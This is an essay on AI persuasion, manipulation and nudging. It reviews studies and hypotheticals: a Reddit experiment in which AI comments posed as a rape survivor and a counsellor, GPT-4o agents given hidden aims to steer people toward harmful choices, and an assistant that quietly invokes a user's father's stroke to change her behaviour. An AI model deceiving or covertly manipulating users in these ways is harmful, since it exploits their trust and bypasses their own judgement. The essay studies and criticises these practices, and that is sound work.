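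The AI's purpose was far more obvious in the open conversation. Participants rated that conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them than a control group rated a chat about autumn, yet it still changed their minds. The AI argued plainly, though it may not have announced its aim beforehand. One difficulty with open persuasion is getting people to listen. Simon lists getting people's attention among the obstacles to AI persuasion in ordinary life, and the researchers paid these participants for their attention.

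### Invented identities on Reddit

People on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-generated comments there from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. The researchers read the comments before posting them, which they said was to keep out anything harmful or unethical.

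Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the AI posted more than 1,700 comments. In some, it posed as a male rape victim who played down his trauma, or as a domestic violence counsellor. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that it also posed as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

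In a draft summary, the researchers said that the AI's comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university later said the results would not be published, so outsiders cannot properly assess this claim. Even if the claim is right, it does not show that deception was responsible. The researchers do not appear to have compared comments that used an invented identity with comments that did not, and AI has also outperformed people in experiments where it claimed no personal experience.

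The forum's users had not consented to the experiment. The forum's rules prohibit undisclosed AI content, and its moderators, who learned of the study only afterwards, said they would have refused permission. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and threatened legal action. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning.

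Tsai's complaint about unwelcome reasons hardly applies here, because these people had asked for counterarguments. But asking for arguments is not the same as agreeing to false testimony. Survivors know things about the effects of an assault that other people do not, so a reader who gives their testimony extra weight is reasoning well. Inventing a survivor exploits that reasoning, which makes it manipulation even without an appeal to emotion. Careful thought would not have protected the reader, who had no way to discover that the survivor did not exist.

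### When good reasons are scarce

Manipulation looks more powerful in experiments where the AI tries to get people to choose something bad for them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to consider imaginary situations with four options, one good and three harmful. Some situations involved purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, where a harmful option might be a product that didn't exist or a subscription that was over budget. Others involved emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend, where a harmful option might be blaming oneself for everything.

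Participants rated the options, talked to a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. A neutral agent tried to help them. A second agent had a hidden aim and earned 100 points if the participant came to prefer a particular harmful option. A third had the same aim and a list of established manipulation strategies.

In the purchasing situations, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4 per cent of cases with the second agent, 59.6 per cent with the third and 28.3 per cent with the neutral agent (the paper's abstract gives 35.8 per cent). In the emotional situations, the figures were 42.3, 41.5 and 12.8 per cent. Most participants thought the manipulative agents were helpful.

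Despite an apparent contradiction, this study and the DeepMind studies agree that adding a list of tactics to a hidden aim achieves little. Sabour and colleagues had only about 40 people in each group, though, so they could have missed a moderate benefit from the list. The second agent was also already manipulative, because it was instructed to consider the participant's psychological vulnerabilities. The large difference is between agents meant to make people choose badly and an agent meant to help them choose well, so it reflects the AI's goal as well as its methods. To isolate the effect of the methods, researchers would need a fourth agent that openly recommended the harmful option and gave its real reasons. That agent would presumably persuade few people, because there are few honest arguments for a harmful option such as a fitness tracker that doesn't exist.

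A less extreme case involves real purchases. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 regular readers of e-books chose one to keep from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. These were picked at random, so there was no general reason to prefer them. According to the summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), people chose sponsored books substantially more often when an AI actively promoted them than when they merely appeared high in search results. But when participants could exchange their book for a dollar, there was no significant evidence that those the AI had persuaded valued their books less. Steering people between books of similar quality may not harm them much, though it serves the seller's interests rather than theirs.

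The experiments suggest that manipulation helps most when the persuader lacks good reasons. Manipulative tactics helped little on public policy, where the model had plenty of facts, and more on fictitious supplements, where it had few. Similarly, the truth constraint weakened the promotion of conspiracy theories far more than it weakened debunking. If this is right, a rule against manipulation would hinder a fraudster much more than a developer trying to correct false beliefs. But the rule might make an honest persuader somewhat less effective when the evidence for a true conclusion is too technical or too dull to hold people's attention.

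The evidence comes mostly from short text conversations with unfamiliar chatbots, and researchers kept the stakes low for ethical reasons. Participants in the DeepMind studies risked a few dollars at most, far less than the "significant harm" required for manipulation to be prohibited under the European Union's AI Act. Akbulut and colleagues did not study companionship, romance, mental health, or attempts to exploit particular people's vulnerabilities. A lonely user who has talked to the same companion chatbot every evening for a year has much more to lose by displeasing it. Appeals to guilt that only irritate a participant in a policy experiment could work very well on that user, even if the chatbot's reasons are poor.

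## Nudges that prompt people to think

Most of the AI systems in the experiments so far argued about a particular claim. An accuracy prompt is instead a short reminder to consider whether news is true before sharing it on social media, and it doesn't indicate which headlines are false. It is hard to classify as either rational persuasion or manipulation. It offers no reasons, so it isn't rational persuasion, but it seems to get people to use their judgement more, whereas manipulation is supposed to work by bypassing their judgement.

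Accuracy prompts are a kind of nudge. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They use it for any way of presenting a choice that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding options or changing incentives much. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* gives the examples of a reminder to see the dentist and a rule that makes people organ donors unless they opt out.

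### Why people share headlines they don't believe

In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues showed about 1,000 Americans 36 headlines from social media, half of them false. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would consider sharing it. The first group was 56 percentage points more likely to call a true headline accurate than a false one, but the second was only 6 points more likely to consider sharing a true headline than a false one. One false headline claimed that over 500 members of a migrant caravan had been arrested with suicide vests. Only 16 per cent of Republicans thought it was accurate, yet 51 per cent would have considered sharing it.

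Pennycook and colleagues propose that people care about accuracy but forget about it because social media draws their attention to other things, such as what will please their friends. When the researchers asked people how important it was to share only accurate content, the most common answer was "extremely important", which counts against the explanation that people don't care much about accuracy.

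Their model treats attention as a switch that turns some considerations on and others off. Suppose a headline is worth +3 to a user because it flatters their party and −5 because it is probably false. A user who thinks only about the party will share it, but one who also thinks about accuracy gets 3 − 5 = −2 and will not. A prompt could therefore change what users do without changing what they value. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* contrasts this with the view that people share falsehoods knowingly, perhaps to cause trouble, in which case a reminder should make no difference.

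To test the idea, Pennycook and colleagues asked some participants to rate the accuracy of one non-political headline before they decided which others to share. They presented this as a pretest for another study. They measured sharing discernment, which is willingness to share true headlines minus willingness to share false ones. In two experiments, with 727 and 780 people, discernment was 2.0 and 2.4 times as high with the prompt as without it. Participants who had seen the prompt rated accuracy no more important than the others did. The prompt had the most effect on the least plausible headlines, as we would expect if people were applying knowledge they already had.

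A further experiment asked participants to judge every headline just before deciding whether to share it. The researchers attributed 51 per cent of the sharing of false headlines to inattention, 33 per cent to mistaken belief and 16 per cent to people sharing what they knew to be false. The 51 per cent figure may be too high, since someone who has just called a headline false might decide not to share it to avoid looking inconsistent. Even if the figure is right, a perfect reminder would stop only about half of the sharing of false headlines.

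### From surveys to Facebook

*Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) combines 20 experiments with 26,863 participants. It includes every relevant experiment their group ran between 2017 and 2020, published or not, so selective publication could not distort the result. On a scale from 0 to 1, average willingness to share false headlines was 0.341 without a prompt and 0.309 with one. For true headlines it was 0.396 and 0.404, not a significant difference. Discernment, the gap between true and false headlines, therefore rose from about 0.055 to 0.095, or by roughly 72 per cent. That percentage is large mainly because people had made so little distinction without a prompt. Willingness to share false headlines fell by only about 10 per cent.

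In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) found a weaker effect when they repeated an experiment from *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, in which a prompt had nearly tripled discernment. They found no effect among their first 701 participants. After recruiting 882 more, as planned if the first stage failed, they found an effect about half the size of the original. They did not correct this result for having tested the data twice, so it is weak evidence on its own.

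The effect seems to extend beyond the United States. Arechar, Allen and colleagues, in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, ran an experiment with 34,286 people. The prompt worked best in countries where people's willingness to share headlines differed most from their own judgements of accuracy, which supports the inattention theory. *Combating misinformation* compared nine interventions among 33,233 Americans and found that many different kinds, not only accuracy prompts, improved discernment.

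These were all surveys, in which nobody actually shared anything. Pennycook and colleagues also sent private messages to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rated as highly untrustworthy. The message asked how accurate they thought one non-political headline was. Over the next 24 hours, the average quality of the news sources these users shared rose by 4.8 per cent, or by 2.1 per cent if the calculation includes days on which they would not have posted anyway. The improvement came from plain retweets and not from posts to which users had added their own words, presumably because people were already paying more attention to those.

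The largest test, which Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024) report in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, was an experiment with 33 million Facebook users that delivered the prompts as advertisements. Among users who had shared misinformation in the previous week, a prompt reduced the probability of sharing any in the next hour by 2.6 per cent, from about 219 in 10,000 to about 213. It did not detectably reduce their sharing of other content. There was no detectable effect over three weeks, during which users saw about three prompts. In a second experiment, on Twitter, users saw almost three prompts a day for more than a week, and the probability of sharing low-quality content fell by 3.7 to 6.3 per cent.

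So the prompts seem to work for roughly as long as people remember them. In *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026), Lin says that even 6 per cent matters when a platform has millions of users and the intervention costs little. But Glauser also reports that researchers worry social media companies are losing interest in such tools.

Prompts may improve how people act on their judgement without improving the judgement itself. In *Trust issues*, a 2025 study of adolescents, a prompt made older participants more likely to share accurate websites and less likely to share inaccurate ones, but it did not affect which sources they trusted.

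### Whether nudges bypass deliberation

Thaler and Sunstein defend nudging partly by arguing that it is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, so it may as well put the salad there. They add that a nudge should leave people better off by their own standards and be easy to opt out of, and that officials should use only nudges they would be willing to defend in public.

Even if nudging is unavoidable, as some claim, that doesn't justify every nudge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train who is bound to bump into other passengers. This doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes. Accuracy prompts can't be defended as unavoidable, because a platform can leave them out. A better defence is that people say they want to share accurate news. The prompts also protect others who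 would otherwise have seen false headlines, so they are only partly paternalistic.

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made the best-known case against nudges in a 2010 essay, which Collins (2018) quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* They argue that a default can reduce people's autonomy even though it leaves them free to choose otherwise, because it influences them by something other than rational persuasion. Their actions then partly reflect the tactics of whoever designed the choice. Hausman and Welch imagine a government that makes people brush their teeth by flashing a subliminal message during television programmes. They think this might threaten liberty more than punishing drivers who don't wear a seat belt, because a driver who complies has at least chosen to. According to Gingerich (2015), they consider attempts to undermine people's control over their deliberation "prima facie as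 threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as is overt coercion".

But Hausman and Welch do not object to every nudge. They accept cooling-off periods, which give people time to reconsider a purchase, because these counteract a weakness without favouring any option. The accuracy prompt looks similar. It makes people share fewer false headlines, but only because of their own judgement of each headline. Still, Hausman (2022) observes in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that paternalistic nudges rely on the same mechanisms that cause the mistakes they are meant to correct. A default savings rate, for example, exploits the inertia that stops people from saving. The prompt arguably does something similar, since it relies on attention being easily redirected.

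The philosopher Neil Levy argues that some nudges support autonomy. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, he defines "nudges to reason" as those that change people's minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence. One example is choosing a messenger whom the audience won't dismiss out of hand. Critics could object that evidence has the same weight whoever presents it, so the choice of messenger must persuade people through something other than reason. The accuracy prompt avoids this objection because it doesn't present any evidence. Geoff Keeling doubts that nudges to reason respect autonomy. Levy replies in *Nudges to reason* that Keeling shows at most that such nudges may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways.

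Levy has extended the argument to ordinary nudges, which he thinks usually work by giving people reasons, even if they don't consciously recognise them as reasons. A default, for example, can be understood as a recommendation from whoever set it, and following a recommendation is often sensible. But this defence depends on the recommendation being good. A website that preselects its most expensive subscription sends the same signal as a pension scheme that preselects a prudent savings rate.

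Sunstein considers an influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. People can disagree about whether defaults meet this test, because "sufficiently" is a matter of degree. The accuracy prompt meets it more clearly, because it does little except invite reflection.

Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff (2017) instead distinguish nudges from boosts by what remains once the intervention stops. A nudge changes behaviour by changing the surroundings, so behaviour should revert when the nudge is removed. A boost builds a skill that people keep, and it needs their cooperation. By this test the accuracy prompt is a nudge, because the Facebook study could detect little of its effect over three weeks. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects to justifying nudges by people's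 supposed irrationality, because this wrongly suggests that educating them is hopeless. Arechar and colleagues also tested four tips for spotting false news, which are closer to a boost. The tips improved discernment only half as much as the prompt, but participants rated them as more helpful.

Suppose the assistant advising the user who stopped taking her blood-pressure tablet could show her an accuracy prompt, tick the "renew my prescription" box in advance, or show her a frightening but accurate picture of the damage a stroke does. These writers do not discuss all three cases, so some of the verdicts below are inferences from their principles.

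| Position | Accuracy prompt | Default setting | Frightening image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaler and Sunstein's defence | Permitted | Permitted if it suits her own aims and is easy to change | Permitted if the developer would defend it openly |
| Hausman and Welch | Permitted, like a cooling-off period | Suspect, unless some default is unavoidable | Suspect if it works by overwhelming her |
| Levy | Permitted, as a nudge to reason | Permitted if it amounts to good advice | Permitted if it helps her grasp the real risk |
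| Sunstein's test for manipulation | Not manipulative | Borderline; better if the page explains it | Manipulative if fear takes the place of reflection |
| Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff | A nudge; a lesson in checking claims would be better | A nudge that teaches her nothing | A nudge, unless she learns to judge the risk |

None of them clearly forbids the accuracy prompt, but the default is more controversial.

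### How well nudges work, and whether they need to be hidden

Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined over 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who receives a nudge does more of the desired behaviour than about 67 per cent of people who don't receive one. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and small studies reach statistical significance only when the effect they measure is large, so an average of published studies will be too high. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected for this in the same year, the estimate fell to 0.04, or about 52 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from no effect.

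The correction depends on assumptions about which studies went unpublished. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem by obtaining the full records of two American organisations that run nudge trials for governments. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in published academic studies. Differences in the nudges may explain some of the gap, but selective publication seems to explain much of it.

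Some nudges may work even though the average effect is close to zero, because that average combines defaults, reminders, labels and other kinds of nudge. The accuracy prompt has better evidence than most, including large field trials and a set of experiments with no failed ones left out. It also fits the general pattern, because its effect was several times smaller on Facebook than in surveys.

The evidence mostly suggests that nudges still work when people are told about them. In 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a form about the medical care they would want at the end of life, with one answer already selected. The default still influenced people who had been warned about it. In 2018, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found a similar result with a default donation to climate protection. *Nudgeability*, a review of when people are susceptible to nudges, concludes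 that nudges have modest effects that do not depend on people being unaware of them.

Accuracy prompts don't need a disguise either. In the experiments that Pennycook and Rand combined, having people rate one headline, supposedly as a pretest, reduced their willingness to share false headlines by 8.2 per cent. Prompts that openly raised the subject, such as by asking how important it was to share only accurate news, reduced it by 11.0 per cent. The Facebook advertisements were open too. There seems to be little need for the subtle approach that Pennycook and colleagues had recommended to keep people from reacting against the prompts. When Arechar and colleagues explained the purpose of the disguised prompt afterwards, 84 per cent of participants felt neutral or positive about it, compared with 97 per cent for the tips. Perhaps some of the others disliked the disguise, though the question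 didn't cover their reasons.

### Prompts written and timed by AI

People tend to ignore a message that never changes. The Twitter campaign used 50 different videos to prevent this, and a language model could write a new prompt every time and fit it to the user. *Shots and Boosters* (2025) proposes an AI agent that first trains people to spot misinformation and later sends short reminders based on their past mistakes. For instance, someone who had repeatedly trusted false medical authorities would get a reminder to check the expertise of the people an article cites. This would be partly a boost, since it is meant to maintain a skill, but the design has not yet been tested.

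More specific prompts carry more risk. *Good news or bad news?* tested one on 40 high school students, telling them that positive news was more likely to be false. The prompt made them much less willing to share misinformation, but also slightly less willing to share true stories. It gave the students a rule of thumb that will sometimes be wrong, whereas a general reminder leaves people to apply their own knowledge.

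AI can go further and supply the facts. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received personalised replies from a language model moved towards the truth by 0.35 points on the study's scale, compared with 0.10 in the control group. But a reply about whether a statement is true is an argument, so it has to meet the standards for arguments, including accuracy and balance. The result also doesn't show that personalising a bare reminder makes it more effective.

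An accuracy prompt can act as a warning if an AI chooses when to show it. Suppose that 10 of every 100 posts a user is about to share are false, and that an AI shows the prompt "Is this accurate?" before 80 per cent of the false ones and 10 per cent of the true ones. The user will see 8 + 9 = 17 prompts, and 8 of those 17 posts, or 47 per cent, will be false. Of the 83 posts without a prompt, only 2, or 2.4 per cent, will be false. A user who notices the pattern will treat the prompt as a warning and its absence as approval. The user then gets the AI's assessment of each post without being told so or given any evidence. A platform could avoid this by showing prompts at random, which would waste most of them on true posts, or by telling users that the AI has flagged the post as possibly false, and why.

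In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" for nudges that software tailors to one person and keeps adjusting. She describes three feedback loops. The system changes what a person sees in response to what that person does. It also sends the data to the company, which may reuse them for other purposes. Finally, it adjusts the choices it offers everyone based on trends across all its users.

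An ordinary default is the same for everyone, so a journalist or a trade union can look at the form and object to it. With a hypernudge, two people may never see the same form, and last week's version may no longer exist. This makes it difficult to apply Thaler and Sunstein's requirement that nudges be publicly defensible. A company can defend its general aim of helping people to save, but nobody can review millions of variations, some of which may work by making a customer anxious at the right moment.

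The result also depends on what the software is designed to maximise. Software designed to find the wording that most reduces the sharing of false headlines might select one that frightens people out of sharing anything. In the figures from Pennycook and Rand, a prompt that lowered willingness to share by 0.1 for both true and false headlines would cut it by 29 per cent for false ones without changing discernment. Software that maximised discernment would avoid this mistake, but somebody would first have to label the headlines as true or false.

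### Asking to be steered

Much of the unease about nudges comes from one person shaping another's choices. This is not a problem when people nudge themselves, which Samuli Reijula and Ralph Hertwig call self-nudging. People might keep biscuits out of sight, turn off notifications, or have part of their salary go straight into savings. They know how the nudge works, chose it for their own reasons and can undo it. Someone who tends to share stories in anger could set up an accuracy prompt on their own phone.

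An AI assistant complicates this because the user lets it design the nudges as well as deliver them. Suppose the woman with the blood-pressure tablets has seen the trial results and now wants to take her tablets, but keeps forgetting, so she asks her assistant to keep her on track. It reminds her every morning and fills in the renewal form for her to confirm, both of which she could have expected. It then detects that she never misses a tablet on days when it has mentioned her father's stroke, and starts to bring him up in passing.

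A user who agreed to a goal probably didn't agree to be influenced towards it without noticing. She can consent to such influence in advance if she understands what kind it will be, but a general request for help doesn't authorise an assistant to use whatever works. Similarly, a patient's consent to an operation covers that operation even though she won't notice it under anaesthetic, but it doesn't cover a different one that the surgeon thinks would do her good.

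The philosopher Luc Bovens (2009) drew a related distinction between knowing that someone uses a type of nudge and being able to recognise each instance of it. He thought that a watchful person should at least be able to recognise each instance in principle. An assistant could meet this requirement without constantly interrupting the user by keeping a record of how it has tried to influence her, which she could read at any time. It should also ask for her consent again before using a new kind of method. If she would be upset to read that the assistant had used her father's stroke to influence her, she probably did not consent to that.

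The assistant's choice is harder when a user who asked for reminders changes her mind. If she wants them to stop, it can ask why, and then it should stop, because it can't reliably tell a lapse from a reconsidered decision. She may be giving in to the weakness she asked it to guard against, like Ulysses, who told his crew in advance to ignore him when he begged to be untied from the mast. But she may also have developed a lasting cough or read something new. Someone who wants a firmer commitment, such as a gambler who asks an app to block betting sites, can agree in advance to a fixed delay before any cancellation takes effect. Like a cooling-off period, this leaves the final decision with the user.

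Consent does less to justify steering someone towards a particular belief. In *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, Grundmann discusses people who don't respond to evidence but whom a nudge might push into true beliefs by triggering automatic mechanisms or even biases. Suppose the woman had asked her assistant to stop her worrying about her kidneys by any means that worked, and it had used repetition and flattery. Her new belief would be true, and she would have asked for it. But it would not rest on the trials, so she might well keep it even if later trials showed that the tablet was harmful. If she asked instead for a reminder to check medical claims before acting on them, she would not be fixing the answer in advance, and the habit of checking could lead her to change her mind again.

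## Training and coaching people to catch their own errors

A reminder to check the facts helps only people who know how to check them, and only for as long as they remember the reminder. Debiasing training aims for a more lasting change by teaching people to recognise a common error and avoid it without help. It also raises fewer worries about manipulation than most nudges, because the trainer explains the method openly and learners can apply it to the trainer's claims.

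### A detective game and a video

Early attempts to train people out of their biases had little success. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested whether a single training session could do better. A research agency of the American intelligence services paid for the work and chose six biases that affect intelligence analysts.

In the first experiment, 243 people either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour. Both the video and the game covered confirmation bias (looking for evidence that fits what one already thinks), the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than other people) and the habit of attributing behaviour to character when the situation explains it. Players searched for a missing neighbour and made judgements that tend to bring out these biases. After each level, they learned how biased their choices were and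 practised on new problems. The second experiment had 238 people and covered three other biases, including giving too much weight to the first information one receives.

| Training | Fall in bias score straight after | Fall 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% |
| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% |

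People who had watched the first video were better at identifying biases than people who had played the game (69 points out of 100, against 59), but their own judgements improved less. Morewedge and colleagues suspect that the game improved judgement more because it gave people feedback and practice, although it also took twice as long.

Players also improved on kinds of confirmation-bias problem that the game had not covered, and two months later they did about as well on these as on the kinds it had covered. But everyone in the experiments received some training, so we can't tell how much people would have improved just from taking similar tests three times.

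### Whether people use the training unprompted

Sceptics accept that training raises test scores but doubt that people use it without a reminder. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested this on business students in Paris who didn't know anyone was measuring their biases. The students played the detective game and, in an apparently unrelated course, decided whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. The potential winnings favour racing, and a graph of past engine failures seems to show that temperature makes no difference. Only students who compare this graph with a second one, of races without failures, can see that the engine will almost certainly fail in the cold.

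Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72 per cent chose to race, compared with 59 per cent of the 182 who had. That is a relative reduction of 19 per cent, although the paper's abstract gives 29 per cent. Most of the trained students still made the wrong choice.

Students chose their own training dates, which determined whether they counted as trained. Better decision-makers might have signed up earlier, and the trained group did score higher on a test of reflective thinking. But the difference remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for those scores. It was larger among the 94 students who played within three days of the case, with 48 per cent of trained students choosing to race against 73 per cent of untrained students. The evidence that the benefit lasts is weaker. Of the 57 students who had played at least six weeks earlier, 63 per cent chose to race, but the group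 is too small to establish that this rate is lower than the untrained group's 72 per cent.

Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found 12 studies that had retested people after at least two weeks or tested them in realistic conditions outside the training. Only the racing study had tested people in realistic conditions. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training helps much in real life. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, reviewed 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. The average effect was 0.26 standard deviations, which would put the average trained student ahead of about 60 per cent of untrained ones. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods.

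In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, two of the reviewers add that confirmation bias proved almost impossible to shift. This conflicts with the racing study and with *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), in which 71 analysts responsible for a European country's risk assessment took a 40-minute training session. Their confirmation bias fell, though they still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions. That study had no untrained group and tested the analysts only on the day of the training. Morewedge is an author of all three favourable studies, so a replication by another team would be valuable.

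Longer training seems to have larger effects. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, compared 113 American students on a semester-long critical thinking course with 284 on other philosophy courses. The course taught five rules, such as ignoring money one has already spent and can't get back. Students improved by 0.9 to 2.0 standard deviations on four of the rules, and the differences were still above 0.8 when they answered new questions 16 months later. They had hardly become more sceptical of good arguments, so they had not just learned to reject everything. But students had chosen their own courses, and only 28 of the trained students answered the final survey.

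Forecasting tournaments provide firmer evidence, because volunteers were randomly assigned to training and the questions concerned real events. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report four years of tournaments in which volunteers estimated probabilities, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. Less than an hour of training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average independent estimates and adjust their forecasts as evidence came in. The training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent, which would lower a score of 0.20 to between 0.18 and 0.19. Nobody could have practised these questions in advance. However, the volunteers knew they were making forecasts, so they didn't have to notice that the training applied.

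Training therefore seems to improve judgement when people know it is relevant, but the evidence that they use it unprompted comes largely from the racing study. An AI assistant might help people apply their training, since it can be present when they are about to make an error.

### The same correction as an answer and as questions

An assistant that points out every error may leave its user no better at noticing the next one. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, therefore tried turning an AI's explanations into questions. About 200 people judged whether statements on divisive subjects were logically valid. For example, a statement might claim that a law worked because crime fell after it was passed. An ordinary explanation would be that something else may have caused the fall. Rephrased as a question, it would be "If crime fell after the law, does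 it follow that the law caused it?"

Danry and colleagues found that people who received questions from an AI were better at spotting flawed statements than people who received explanations or no help, even though the AI was always right and those who received explanations could have scored perfectly by agreeing with it. The study tested people only while the AI was helping. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for designers, recommends the technique but warns that measures against relying too much on AI can backfire.

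A probability problem shows what the questions can add. Suppose the woman with the blood-pressure tablets tests positive on a screening test for kidney damage. One per cent of patients like her have kidney damage. The test detects 99 per cent of cases but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy patients. She concludes that she has a 99 per cent chance of having kidney damage. These percentages come from *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors.

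An assistant that gives answers could tell her that the probability is about 17 per cent. Of 10,000 such patients, 100 have kidney damage, and 99 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 patients without kidney damage, 495 also test positive. So 99 of the 594 positive results are correct, or one in six.

An assistant that asks questions could take her through the same steps:

1. "Out of 10,000 patients like you, how many have kidney damage?" One per cent of 10,000 is 100.
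2. "How many of those will test positive?" She works out that it is 99.
3. "And how many of the other 9,900?" Five per cent of 9,900 is 495.
4. "So what share of the people with a positive result have kidney damage?" She gets 99 / (99 + 495) = 1/6.
5. "Why did 99 per cent seem right at first?" She realises that she had confused the share of ill people who test positive with the share of people with positive tests who are ill.

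The fifth question is probably the most useful one for the future, because she will meet the same confusion in other forms. If the assistant had asked "Aren't most positive results false?", it would have given her the answer phrased as a question. The benchmark likewise counts a tutor's correct explanation that most positives are false as giving away a substantial part of the solution. It also holds back a problem about commuters and rain, with the same structure, to check whether the learner can solve it without the original story.

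Asking questions first delays a direct answer that takes 20 seconds to read, and a frightened patient may want it at once. The assistant could give her the answer straight away and offer to go through the reasoning later.

### Committing to an answer first

Questions help only if people try to answer them. An interface can encourage this by withholding the AI's advice until the user has made a decision. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this design, and two others that made people wait for the advice or ask for it, with 199 people who were asked to change the ingredients of meals to reduce carbohydrates. People were less likely to follow wrong advice with these designs than when the advice appeared immediately with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard. A company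 that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would probably drop those designs.

Training can also have people answer first. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* describes a short online exercise in which people answer three questions that expose common biases, read the correct answers and write a summary of what they learned. They did better on a test of reflective thinking, though they took it immediately afterwards.

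Forecasting assistants let users choose whether to think first or ask first. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people forecast six future events with a language model to consult. Some had an assistant told to reason like the best human forecasters, by breaking problems into parts and looking for errors in its own thinking. Others had a "noisy" assistant, told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

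People using either assistant made forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than the control group's. Excluding one question that drew some extreme answers, the gains were 41 per cent with the good assistant and 29 per cent with the noisy one. The noisy assistant may have supplied useful facts along with its bad estimates, or discussing a question at all may have made people think harder about it. A simpler explanation is that the control group had a less capable model, and the comparison can't separate these possibilities. In an earlier tournament, GPT-4's own forecasts were not statistically significantly better than chance, so it seems unlikely that people gained only by copying its numbers. Everyone still had the assistant while forecasting, so these gains, unlike those in the tournaments, don't show whether people became more skilled.

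### Socratic chatbots and devil's advocates

The newest systems tailor their questions to the user's argument. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) reports a classroom trial of a Socratic chatbot called MAIKE. Students wrote an essay alone for about 30 minutes and then revised it with a chatbot for about an hour. MAIKE diagnoses weaknesses in the argument, asks critical questions, reviews the revision and keeps a record of the student's progress. The comparison group used the same language model with a single tutoring instruction and none of these features. The researchers assigned students to the two systems at random and called both "the chatbot", so neither the underlying model nor the label could explain a difference. The session ended with a questionnaire and didn't include a second essay written alone, so the trial can't show whether MAIKE improves students' arguments after they stop using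 it.

*Critical Inker* (2026) describes a prototype that maps the logical structure of a text and asks the writer about specific steps. One user appreciated that it "let me think for myself", but it sometimes asked about points that users thought they had already covered. Its judgements of whether an argument was valid were correct 87 per cent of the time, so it could question a sound step or miss a faulty one. Such errors matter less when the tool asks a question than when it gives a verdict, because the writer can answer that the step is fine, but a less confident writer might delete a sound step.

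Some researchers judge Socratic chatbots mainly by their behavior. In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026), users compared two chatbots, judging, for example, which asked for more evidence and which used the names of fallacies without explaining them. These ratings help designers, but a user may enjoy a probing conversation about fallacies and still fail to recognize one later.

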